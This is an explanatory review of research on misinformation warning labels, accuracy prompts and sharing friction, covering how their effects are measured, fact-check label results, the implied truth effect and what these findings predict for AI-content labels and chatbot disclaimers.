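# Do warnings and friction change behavior? The evidence from misinformation research and what it predicts for AI disclosure

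## How is the effect of a warning measured?

Online platforms use warnings and small obstacles to make people believe and share fewer falsehoods. Researchers began studying these measures because of worry about "fake news" during the 2016 US presidential election, and the COVID-19 pandemic prompted many more studies. Psychologists and political scientists have tested them in surveys and, less often, on live social media. AI companies and platforms now put notices on AI-made pictures, on chatbot answers that may be wrong and on requests that a chatbot turns down, but researchers have had much less time to study how people respond to these. The misinformation findings can help predict those responses, but how far to trust the predictions depends on what the studies measured.

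### Misinformation measures and AI notices

A warning label is a notice on one item that marks it as false, disputed or misleading. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) gives "False Information. Checked by independent fact-checkers" as a typical wording. Someone has to examine an item before a platform can label it, so labels tend to appear late.

An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about accuracy without labeling any particular item true or false. Pennycook and Rand (2022) describe several versions in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. In the one they tested most often, participants rate the accuracy of a single neutral headline before they see any others. Another is a 30-second video.

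Friction is an extra step, delay or limit before an action such as sharing. Gizmodo reported that TikTok users who try to share certain videos must first click past a pop-up with the question "Are you sure you want to share this video?" *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) points out that putting such a step before every share slows harmful and harmless posts alike. TikTok uses its pop-up only for videos it has flagged as unverified, which also carry a warning banner. If people share those videos less, the cause could be the banner, the extra click or both, and finding out which would require testing them separately.

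Among AI notices, labels on AI-generated content, such as Meta's "AI info" tag, are the most similar to warning labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier research between two types of label. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how the content was made. A harm label, such as "misleading", warns that the content may deceive. A process label is poor evidence about whether content is true, because AI can draw a correct map and a person can forge a letter by hand.

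An uncertainty flag marks a chatbot answer, or part of one, where the model may be wrong, for instance with a coloured underline beneath a doubtful date. Most chatbot users know the cruder blanket disclaimer, a fixed line under every answer warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who tried a warning tool for chatbot conversations found its warnings most helpful when they pointed to a specific problem. One wrote, "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination," meaning a claim the model had made up.

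A refusal explanation is the reason a chatbot gives when it declines a request. If someone asks for an email written in a bank's name, the chatbot might simply refuse, or it might explain that it does not write messages that impersonate a company. Since the chatbot has already withheld what the user wanted, the outcome to measure is whether the user then rephrases the request, drops it or takes it elsewhere.

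### From notice to action

Safety researchers studied warnings on pesticides and industrial equipment long before social media posts carried labels. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, set out a model from that work. In the model, a person notices the warning, keeps attending to it, understands and remembers it, reconciles it with existing beliefs, feels motivated to comply and, possibly, acts. The process can stop at any stage, according to *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. Studies of online notices usually measure a simpler sequence: noticing, understanding, belief, stated intention and action.

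Eye-tracking gives the most direct evidence of whether people notice a warning. *Visual Attention to Fake News Flags in Social Media News Posts* (Kießling, Wiedmann and Figl, 2022) found that coloured flags on a post drew more visual attention when they marked the news article than when they marked the user or the source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or unlabelled. The labels split people's attention into more and shorter fixations but did not increase total viewing time. These people were in a laboratory, and someone scrolling through a feed may never look at the label.

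A reader who does see a notice can still misread it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people correctly linked "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users can take a chatbot disclaimer such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty, when it is meant to put them on guard.

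"Belief" covers two separate things: whether people believe the notice, and whether it makes them believe the content less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a persuasive message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how far the message moved their views, how accurate they judged it or how willing they were to share it. A blanket disclaimer has a further handicap here because it contains little that is new to people. In a US survey of 1,503 people in May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found that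 70% already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

Belief and the intention to share are also only loosely linked. Pennycook and Rand note that people who can tell true headlines from false ones when asked often fail to use that ability when they decide what to share, and accuracy prompts target this problem. Sharing can also change when belief does not. One possible reason fact-check labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers, according to a report in The Psychologist, is that these people worry about their reputation if they share labelled content. The chain therefore lists places where a notice can fail, but not every step has to happen for behavior to change.

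Most studies measure only sharing intention, which is what people in a survey say they would share. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, for example, participants imagined seeing a headline on social media and rated how likely they would be to share it, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 6 ("extremely likely"). Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared such answers with actual sharing on Twitter. Across nearly 70 political headlines, those that more survey participants were willing to share had also been shared more on Twitter, with a correlation of a little under 0.5 (a perfect match would be 1). That is decent evidence that surveys can identify which headlines are shared more, but it doesn't show that the individuals who say they would share a headline actually would. Mosleh and colleagues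 also warn that an intervention could lower stated intentions without changing what people share on Twitter.

### Points, percentages and discernment

Suppose 40 of 100 people share a false headline when they see no notice, and 30 of 100 share it when they see one. Sharing falls by 10 percentage points (40 minus 30), a relative reduction of 25% (10 divided by 40). A fall from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100 is also a 25% reduction, but only one percentage point, so a relative figure means little without the starting level. Pennycook and Rand report that accuracy prompts lowered sharing intentions for false headlines by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 10% of the starting level of 0.341.

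For answers on a rating scale, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If believability ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of −0.2 standard deviations is a fall of 5 points. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, about 42 of 100 people who saw the notice would rate the item above the control group's average, compared with 50 of 100 people in the control group, who saw no notice. Measuring effects in standard deviations lets researchers compare different outcomes. In the first experiment of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations and willingness to share by 0.15.

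Any of these figures can mislead if it covers only false items, because a person may share fewer falsehoods simply by sharing less of everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend, in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, that researchers test true and false items together and look first at discernment, which is the average rating (or rate of sharing) for true items minus the average for false ones.

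| | Share the true headline | Share the false headline | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 |
| Friction | 40 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 8 |
| Good label | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 |

Friction and the label reduce sharing of the false headline by similar amounts, 8 and 10 people respectively. But friction also stops 10 people from sharing the true headline, so discernment drops from 10 to 8. The label doesn't change how many people share the true headline, so discernment doubles from 10 to 20.

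Subtraction is a little unfair to friction, which cut the sharing of true and false headlines by exactly one fifth each. People still share five true headlines for every four false ones, so their followers see fewer headlines in the same mix. Guay and colleagues allow for comparing the two by ratio as well as by subtraction. Friction leaves the quality of sharing unchanged by ratio and makes it slightly worse by subtraction. Neither calculation supports the idea that friction helped people tell true from false.

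The balance shifts again when true posts outnumber false ones, as they do on social media. If users see 900 true posts and 100 false ones and share them at the rates in the table, friction prevents 8 false shares and loses 90 true ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the posts are. Someone who thinks one dangerous health rumour matters more than a dozen ordinary news stories could defend it. Plain discernment weights a true share and an avoided false share equally, and Guay and colleagues ask researchers who prefer other weights to declare them before the experiment begins.

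Most studies of misinformation warnings report the difference between the average ratings people give to true and false items. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that this difference can change even when people's ability to tell true from false stays the same. In the paper's model, raters with constant ability scored headlines from 1 to 7. The difference was 0.997 when they used the whole scale and 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. A warning that only made people give more extreme ratings could therefore appear to improve their judgment, which is a reason to be cautious about small gains. Higham and colleagues prefer a statistic from signal detection theory, the area under the ROC curve, which barely changed across their scenarios. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating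 than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

A fair test of a chatbot disclaimer likewise measures both how often people accept wrong answers, which is called overreliance, and how often they accept right ones. A disclaimer that made users distrust every answer would eliminate overreliance but also make the chatbot useless.

### Surveys, platform trials and before-and-after comparisons

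Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, usually for pay, and randomly assign them to see posts with or without a notice. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the notice. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 such experiments with 14,133 participants, who saw either no labels or labels on a high proportion of the false posts. Researchers can also ask participants what they believe, which a platform's records of clicks and shares don't show.

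The weakness of survey experiments is their artificial setting. Participants have agreed to read the posts, and Pennycook and Rand found that accuracy prompts had larger effects on more attentive participants, which suggests that a distracted public would respond less. Researchers also choose the mix of items, and often about half are false, whereas outright falsehoods make up a small part of what people see on social media. Coverage, the share of items needing a label that have one, tends to be far higher in a survey than on any platform.

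Platform trials also assign people at random, but they measure real behavior instead of stated intentions. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* reports two such trials, in which researchers delivered accuracy prompts as ads to randomly chosen users. The Facebook trial included about 33 million people, and the Twitter trial included 75,763. Such trials are hard to arrange from outside a company. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, lists the lack of rules for sharing data with researchers as one of the main obstacles.

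Even a very large trial can give a misleading result, because many users assigned to see a notice never see it. If a prompt lowers sharing by 10 points among those who see it, but only one in five does, the average for the whole group falls by just 2 points, which may be too small to detect. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two field studies, reported in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior*, and concluded that missed treatment, rather than an ineffective intervention, probably explained their results. They also found that effects could be significant in opposite directions depending on the time window (one hour, six hours or a day after the treatment). Researchers can guard against picking the most favorable window by publishing their analysis plan in advance, but readers should still check whether a result holds in more than one.

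Researchers can estimate a warning's effect without an experiment by comparing sharing in the weeks before and after a platform introduces a label or pop-up. This measures real behavior in response to the notice the public sees, but without random assignment, anything else that changed in those weeks could explain the difference. For example, interest in election rumours fades after an election whether or not a platform labels them. Comparing a single post's sharing before and after it is labelled has a similar problem, because fact-checkers tend to reach a post once it has spread widely, when its sharing may be about to decline anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by tracking similar posts that never received a label over the same days, but they then have to assume that sharing of both sets would have changed in the same way without the labels.

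## Do fact-check labels reduce belief and sharing?

Fact-check labels reduce both belief and sharing in survey experiments. When Martel and Rand pooled their 21 experiments, people who saw fact-checkers' labels on a high proportion of the false posts believed false headlines 27.6% less than people who saw no labels, and were 24.7% less willing to share them. The effects were smaller, but still present, among people who distrust fact-checkers. But research has also found that some kinds of warning make people doubt true news.

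### How large is the effect?

According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), the experiments took place in 2021 and 2022 with 14,133 U.S. participants. Ten measured belief and 11 measured sharing intention. Each participant judged 12 to 36 headlines. In most experiments, these came from pools of more than 100 that mixed pro-Democratic and pro-Republican stories. Sixteen of the experiments ran across eight recruitment sites. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a few unusual headlines or one site's participants.

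Both of Martel and Rand's figures are relative reductions. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) also report the starting level in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*. In May 2017 they recruited 2,994 people, most of whom saw nine political headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Three headlines were true, three were false and favoured Donald Trump, and three were false and went against him. Some participants saw a fact-checkers' tag under four of the six false headlines. Without any warning, an average of 29% judged a false headline somewhat or very accurate. The figure was 19% for headlines tagged "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" and 16% for those tagged "Rated false" by the same two organisations.

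Those are falls of 10 and 13 percentage points, or relative reductions of 34% and 45%. The average rating on the study's four-point accuracy scale fell from 1.96 to 1.73 and 1.62 respectively, relative reductions of only 12% and 17%. The effects were 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations. All of these figures come from the same answers, so Martel and Rand's 27.6% does not necessarily mean that 27.6% fewer people believed each headline.

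Results also vary considerably between studies. An earlier test of the "Disputed" tag by Pennycook and Rand found a fall of only 3.7 percentage points. Clayton and colleagues suspect that their participants were unusually alert because they had rated political statements for accuracy before the experiment. *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), a synthesis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, combined 18 studies of content labels and found an average effect of 0.72 standard deviations. Individual results ranged from 0.09 to 2.88, so the average does not reliably predict the effect of any particular label. Results for political misinformation were more consistent and averaged 0.35, close to what Clayton and colleagues found, although the synthesis includes their study.

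The evidence on sharing is weaker than the evidence on belief. Clayton and colleagues found that neither tag measurably changed how likely people said they were to share a headline. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, an experiment with 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users, found that labels reduced sharing intentions less than they reduced trust in the posts. The 11 sharing experiments in the pooled analysis outweigh Clayton's single null result, but they too measured what people said they would do.

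### People who distrust fact-checkers

Labels could work on average but fail among the people who see and share the most misinformation. A small part of the American public sees most of it, and conservatives share more of it than liberals do. Conservatives also trust fact-checkers less. If labels worked only on people who already trusted fact-checkers, they would do little where misinformation circulates most.

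Martel and Rand built an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers and tested it on 1,000 people. The measure predicted whether someone would choose to see warning labels in a later task. Republicans scored lower than Democrats, and the gap was wider among people with more knowledge of how news works and stronger analytic thinking, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the distrust.

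Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, labels still reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and sharing intentions by 16.7%. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists five explanations that Martel and Rand consider possible:

- People can accept that one headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general.
- They may fear for their reputation if they share something that carries a public warning.
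- Some Republicans may report distrust because their party's leaders voice it, without holding it deeply.
- People may trust fact-checkers' skill but object to how they choose what to check.
- A label may prompt people to look harder at a headline and notice for themselves that it is implausible.

The results give some support to the point about reputation. Among the most distrustful, labels reduced belief less than half as much as in the whole sample, but reduced sharing about two thirds as much. This would be expected if some of them still believed a labelled headline but didn't want to be seen sharing it. Martel's 2023 thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, which contains an earlier version of the analysis, similarly found that the effect of labels on belief varied with trust in fact-checkers, but found no evidence that their effect on sharing did.

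Labels can still fail with a committed audience. Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, showed 1,078 Americans four posts in which Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 election. About half saw the posts with Twitter's "disputed" tag. The tag made no significant difference overall among the 290 Trump voters. However, Trump voters with high political knowledge rated the posts as more truthful with the tag, by 0.32 standard deviations, as did those who had initially doubted that there was mass fraud, by 0.36. Blanchar and Norris had not predicted this backfire and urge caution about it because it rests on small groups. They are more confident that the tag worked less well on Trump voters who knew more about politics.

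Clayton and colleagues, by contrast, found that their tags worked about equally well whether or not a false headline suited the reader's politics. They suggest this is because most participants had never seen the headlines before and so had little invested in them. But most people had already made up their minds about the election-fraud claim, which came from the sitting president. Labels seem to have the most effect on claims the reader hasn't seen before.

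### Wording and source

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed earlier research and concluded that labels generally work across party lines, though the effect depends on how a platform implements them and what content they are attached to. Wording is the clearest example of how implementation matters. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" lowered accuracy ratings by 0.11 points more than "Disputed" did, a statistically significant difference. "Disputed" can suggest that reasonable people disagree, or that the platform is unsure whether to stand behind the fact-check. Facebook used that word for about a year from December 2016, and Twitter used it in its tag on Trump's posts. The poor result with Trump voters may therefore be partly due to the vague word as well as the famous claim, but Blanchar and Norris did not test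 firmer wording.

Explaining why a post is misleading also seems to increase trust in a label slightly. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants gave bare expert flags an average trust rating of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave notes with explanations 0.63. These ratings don't measure the labels' effect on belief.

It is less clear who should issue the warning. *Journalistic interventions matter*, a national survey of 1,003 US adults, found that respondents judged labels from fact-checkers to be more effective than labels from algorithms or other users. Experiments that measured the effects directly have had mixed results. One found that fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than labels credited to the news media, the public or AI. Another found that, among liberals, labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms reduced belief equally.

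*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* compared warnings from the platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI tool. Participants scrolled through eight posts, four of them false, with warnings on the false ones. All four kinds of warning lowered trust in the false posts, and all except those from other users reduced sharing intentions. The AI tool's warnings lowered trust slightly more than the others, but only among people with little trust in news organisations, who may see fact-checkers as part of the same establishment. The experiment dates from May 2023, when few people had much experience of AI making mistakes, so the ranking may have changed since, though different audiences probably still trust different labellers.

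### Before, during or after reading

A platform can also choose when to show the verdict. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with a total of 2,683 people, who rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again, this time without tags.

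People who had seen fact-check tags after each headline misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, and those who had seen the tags alongside the headline misjudged 8.6% fewer. People who had seen the tags beforehand misjudged 6.6% more headlines than the control group in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other.

Brashier and colleagues explain this order by arguing that people store both the falsehood and the correction, and that the correction fades from memory. A verdict that arrives just after someone has committed to an answer works as feedback, which people tend to remember. A warning in advance may make the correction harder to remember if readers then ignore the headline and never learn to connect it with the word "false". The order is hard to reconcile with the idea that falsehoods persist because people refuse to revise their beliefs, since a warning in advance should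 then work best, before there is any belief to revise.

Showing tags after reading is less useful to platforms than the 25.3% suggests. For false headlines alone, tags shown after reading lowered belief a week later by about as much as tags shown during reading, and the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage came mainly from true headlines, which the study had tagged as "true", whereas fact-check labels on social media usually mark only falsehoods. Participants also rated every headline, while someone scrolling through a feed may form no judgment for a later tag to correct. A reader who sees the tag afterwards has also already had a chance to share the post.

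The benefit of a warning may also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* compared warnings shown before, during and after false headlines, and concluded that the warnings helped briefly but partisan bias returned with time.

### The cost to true news

A warning about falsehoods can lower belief in things that are true. Psychologists first studied this "tainted truth effect" in eyewitnesses. People warned that they may have received misinformation sometimes overcorrect and recognise fewer true details of the event.

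Clayton and colleagues found something similar with a general warning. Some participants saw a message, modelled on one Facebook had placed at the top of its News Feed, that warned them about misleading articles and gave tips for spotting them. It lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and that of true headlines by 0.12 points. Tags on individual headlines, in contrast, had no statistically significant effect on belief in true headlines. The general warning didn't make the tags more effective.

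*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same harm to belief in true news among 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in a treatment group read two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. All participants then rated two false and three true statements. Half of the treatments copied existing practice. The other half were rewritten to try to avoid this harm, for example by focusing a fact-check on the claim rather than the politician who made it, but they did no better in almost every comparison.

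The two studies used the same four-point accuracy scale, so their American results are comparable. The table shows changes in average ratings compared with people who received no warning or treatment.

| Study | Warning or treatment | False items | True items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues | "Rated false" tag on the item | −0.34 | no significant change |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Disputed" tag on the item | −0.24 | no significant change |
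| Clayton and colleagues | General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Hoes and colleagues | Fact-check focused on the claim | −0.37 | no significant change |
| Hoes and colleagues | Fact-check focused on the politician | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Hoes and colleagues | Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no significant change |
| Hoes and colleagues | Tips for spotting biased news | no significant change | −0.10 |
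| Hoes and colleagues | News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Hoes and colleagues | The same, noting that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Warnings work better the more precisely they target a particular claim. Tags and fact-checks lowered belief in false items by 0.24 to 0.37 points, with little or no loss of belief in true items. General messages lowered belief in false items less and in most cases also lowered belief in true ones. In Poland, both kinds of fact-check also reduced belief in false statements, but the one focused on the claim lowered belief in true statements by 0.16 points. In Hong Kong, nothing had a statistically significant effect, perhaps because the sample was younger.

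There is good evidence that labels on individual items improve discernment on net, which is the usual reply to worries about their effect on true news. A tag that lowers belief in a false headline by 0.34 points and doesn't affect belief in true headlines raises discernment by about that amount. Both American fact-checks in the study by Hoes and colleagues also improved discernment significantly. None of the other treatments they tested improved it in the United States or Poland, and in Poland news coverage of misinformation without any context made it worse.

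A fact-check that lowers belief in false statements more than in true ones may still do more harm than good, because people see far more true news than false. The fact-check focused on the politician lowered belief by 0.35 points per false statement and 0.11 per true one. If someone reads more than about three true statements for every false one, and the doubt spreads to all of them, the total loss of belief in true statements exceeds the total reduction in belief in false ones. The doubt may not last, though. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, both the loss of belief in true statements and the benefit had disappeared.

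Even without a warning, people lean towards doubting news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news much more accurate than false news, but they were 0.32 standard deviations better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Making people more sceptical therefore adds to their existing bias towards doubt.

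Part of the drop in belief in true headlines may come from how researchers design their studies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that scepticism can rise because a study contains more false items than true ones. Clayton and colleagues showed six false headlines and three true ones. People with and without the general warning saw the same headlines, so that mix alone can't explain their result. But it could have made the warning seem justified and so strengthened its effect, which an ordinary news feed would not do.

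Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish better judgment from general doubt. They measure how well people tell true from false (sensitivity) separately from how readily people call anything false (response bias). Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F), where H is the share of true headlines people accept, F is the share of false headlines they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve.

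Suppose people accept 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.05. After a general warning, they accept 60% and 21%. Belief in false headlines has dropped by almost a third, but sensitivity is still about 1.05 because people have become more skeptical of all headlines, including true ones. A label that reduced acceptance of false headlines to 21% and left true ones at 70% would raise sensitivity to 1.33. But it would do so by giving readers the answer, so they might be no better at judging unlabeled headlines.

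Pfänder and Altay have begun to reanalyse the raw data from many experiments in this way. In a June 2025 presentation, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they said it was not yet clear whether interventions aimed at individuals help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical. These interventions include media literacy lessons and other measures as well as labels, and labels on specific false items are more likely than the others to help people tell the difference.

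### Wrong, sparse and everyday labels

In the main experiments described here, only false headlines carried warnings, so the labels were always right. Real fact-checkers sometimes err, and many posts are partly true or depend on interpretation. A mistaken label would presumably lower belief in a true story much as a correct one lowers belief in a false story. Readers who noticed the mistake might then trust later labels less, but these experiments can't show how many errors that would take.

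Coverage in these studies was also unusually high. Martel and Rand's participants saw labels on a high proportion of the false posts, Clayton and colleagues tagged four of six false headlines, and Brashier and colleagues tagged every headline. On social media, fact-checkers reach only a small fraction of false content. If labels cut sharing of labelled posts by 24.7%, but only one false post in ten is labelled, total sharing of falsehoods falls by about 2.5%, assuming labelled posts would otherwise be shared as often as the rest. The reduction would be even smaller if the missing labels made the other nine posts look true. Brashier and colleagues suggest that scarcity might have one advantage, because people may be more surprised by a "false" tag they seldom see and so remember it for longer.

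Participants in these studies also saw a few dozen headlines at most, usually in one sitting, and knew they were taking part in research. People who see the same label every day for a year might stop noticing it, or they might learn from experience that it is usually right. A fifteen-minute experiment can't show which of these happens.

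## Do labels on some items make unlabelled ones seem true?

Sometimes they do. If readers assume that a post without a label has passed a check, they will believe unlabelled falsehoods more than they would if the platform had no labels. This is called the implied truth effect. Two papers that measured it found that belief in unlabelled items rose by roughly a fifth to a third as much as belief in labelled items fell. Other experiments have found no significant effect. Even a small effect matters, because most falsehoods on social media carry no label.

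### What readers can infer from a missing label

Suppose 40 of 100 posts are false, and fact-checkers label 30% of the false ones (12 posts) and none of the true ones. Of the 88 unlabelled posts, 28 are false, so the probability that an unlabelled post is false is about 32%, compared with 40% for any post before labelling.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general version. If *p* is the share of posts that are false and *c* is coverage (here, the share of false posts that carry a label), then

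P(false | no label) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

The result is below *p* whenever coverage is above zero, so readers are right to trust unlabelled posts a little more, as long as they have roughly the right idea of coverage. The 28 unlabelled false posts gain some undeserved credibility, but the 12 labelled ones lose more. The same formula applies to any notice that reaches only some of the items it should, including AI labels on pictures and uncertainty flags on chatbot answers.

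Readers trust unlabelled posts too much when they overestimate coverage. In the table, actual coverage stays at 30% while the reader's estimate of it varies. The reader in this example believes every label and has no other way to tell true posts from false ones.

| What the reader assumes | Belief in an unlabelled post | Average belief in the 40 false posts |
|---|---|---|
| (No labels on the platform) | 60% | 60% |
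| A missing label means nothing | 60% | 42% |
| Coverage is 30% (correct) | 68% | 48% |
| Coverage is 75% | 86% | 60% |
| Coverage is 90% | 94% | 66% |

On average, a reader who assumes 75% coverage believes the false posts as much as they would without labels, and a reader who assumes 90% coverage believes them more than they would without labels.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, built a fuller model where readers also allow for mistakes by fact-checkers. In this model, warnings made readers believe the labelled headlines less and the unlabelled ones more, whatever values the researchers chose for the reader's starting belief, the chance that a headline is checked and the chance that the check is wrong. Belief in unlabelled headlines rises because a missing warning can mean either that nobody checked the headline or that someone checked it and found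 it true.

The model therefore predicts that the effect will disappear if fact-checkers also mark the headlines they find to be true. In the example above, suppose they check 30% of all posts and tag 12 as false and 18 as true. The untagged posts are then 28 false and 42 true. That is 40% false, the same share as among all posts, so a missing tag carries no information. The effect disappears only if fact-checkers check true and false posts at the same rate. If they checked 30% of the false posts but only 10% of the true ones, 34% of untagged posts would be false, and a missing tag would still be some evidence that a post is true.

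### Experiments with fact-check labels

Pennycook and colleagues tested these predictions on American workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk. In the first experiment, in July and August 2017, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw Facebook's "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it by 0.032. It raised ratings of untagged headlines in the same group by 0.011, about a third as much, with similar increases for false and true ones. When the researchers asked some of this group what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

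The "Disputed" tag was easy to overlook, so the second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. The 1,568 participants were all willing to share political content on social media. They said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw both "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

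| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as it fell for stamped ones. Across true and false headlines together, the rise was about a third as large as the fall, as in the first experiment. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect. It also reduced the share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines from 38.3% to 16.0%. This is good evidence for the model's explanation, because adding the stamps changed both what people inferred and what they were willing to share.

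However, when some true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, people became less willing to share the true headlines without one, by almost 6 points. Fact-checkers could never verify more than a small fraction of the accurate news on a platform, so most of it would have no stamp.

The second experiment also made it unusually easy to infer that unlabelled headlines were likely to be true. Participants read at the start that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and those who saw only "FALSE" stamps read that headlines found to be true would stay unlabelled. Half of all the headlines were false, but only 4 of the 20 unstamped ones were, so a careful reader should have trusted the unstamped ones much more. On a platform that labels a few percent of falsehoods, the same reader should barely change their mind, so a large effect there would require people to greatly overestimate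 that share.

Other researchers have tested for the effect and not found it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) included a condition in which every false headline carried a "false" label. Every unlabelled headline was therefore true, yet ratings of those headlines did not rise significantly. This matches Clayton and colleagues' null result for true headlines. But Altay and Gilardi divided 1,976 people among five conditions, and a study of that size could easily miss a gain as small as the one in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, which had thousands of participants and found a rise of only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. Both null results also concern true headlines, and the worry is mainly about false ones.

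### From implied truth to implied authenticity

AI labels raise a similar worry, that unlabelled images look more genuine when other images carry them. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* called this a possible "implied un-manipulated effect", and researchers now usually call it the implied authenticity effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for this effect in an experiment. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users each looked at 12 posts in Instagram's format, most of them about politics. Six showed news photographs of real events. The other six showed AI-made or AI-altered pictures that had already circulated on social media. In one, the boxer Mike Tyson appeared to hold a Palestinian flag in the ring.

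The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no labels, a process label ("AI-generated") or a harm label ("Misleading"). In both label groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, were labelled. Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had happened, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

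The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried it by 0.091 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. The "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093 points. The wording may matter more than these similar results suggest, because the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so both groups learned how the image was made.

Unlabelled pictures gained 0.019 points, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of what labelled ones lost. The 95% confidence interval was 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so the gain is probably real but could be anywhere from negligible to more than a third of the labels' direct effect.

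Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled photographs and unlabelled AI images separately. Genuine photographs gained 0.024 points, a significant increase, and AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. If that difference is real, the labels would mostly make people more willing to believe genuine photographs. But the study was too small to show that the two gains differ, and the researchers call the evidence weak.

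The study also can't show whether older or less experienced users would draw the same inference from a missing label. Participants were 31 years old on average and rated their own internet skills at 4.3 out of 5, and only four were 65 or older. Older participants tended to see the pictures as more authentic, with or without labels.

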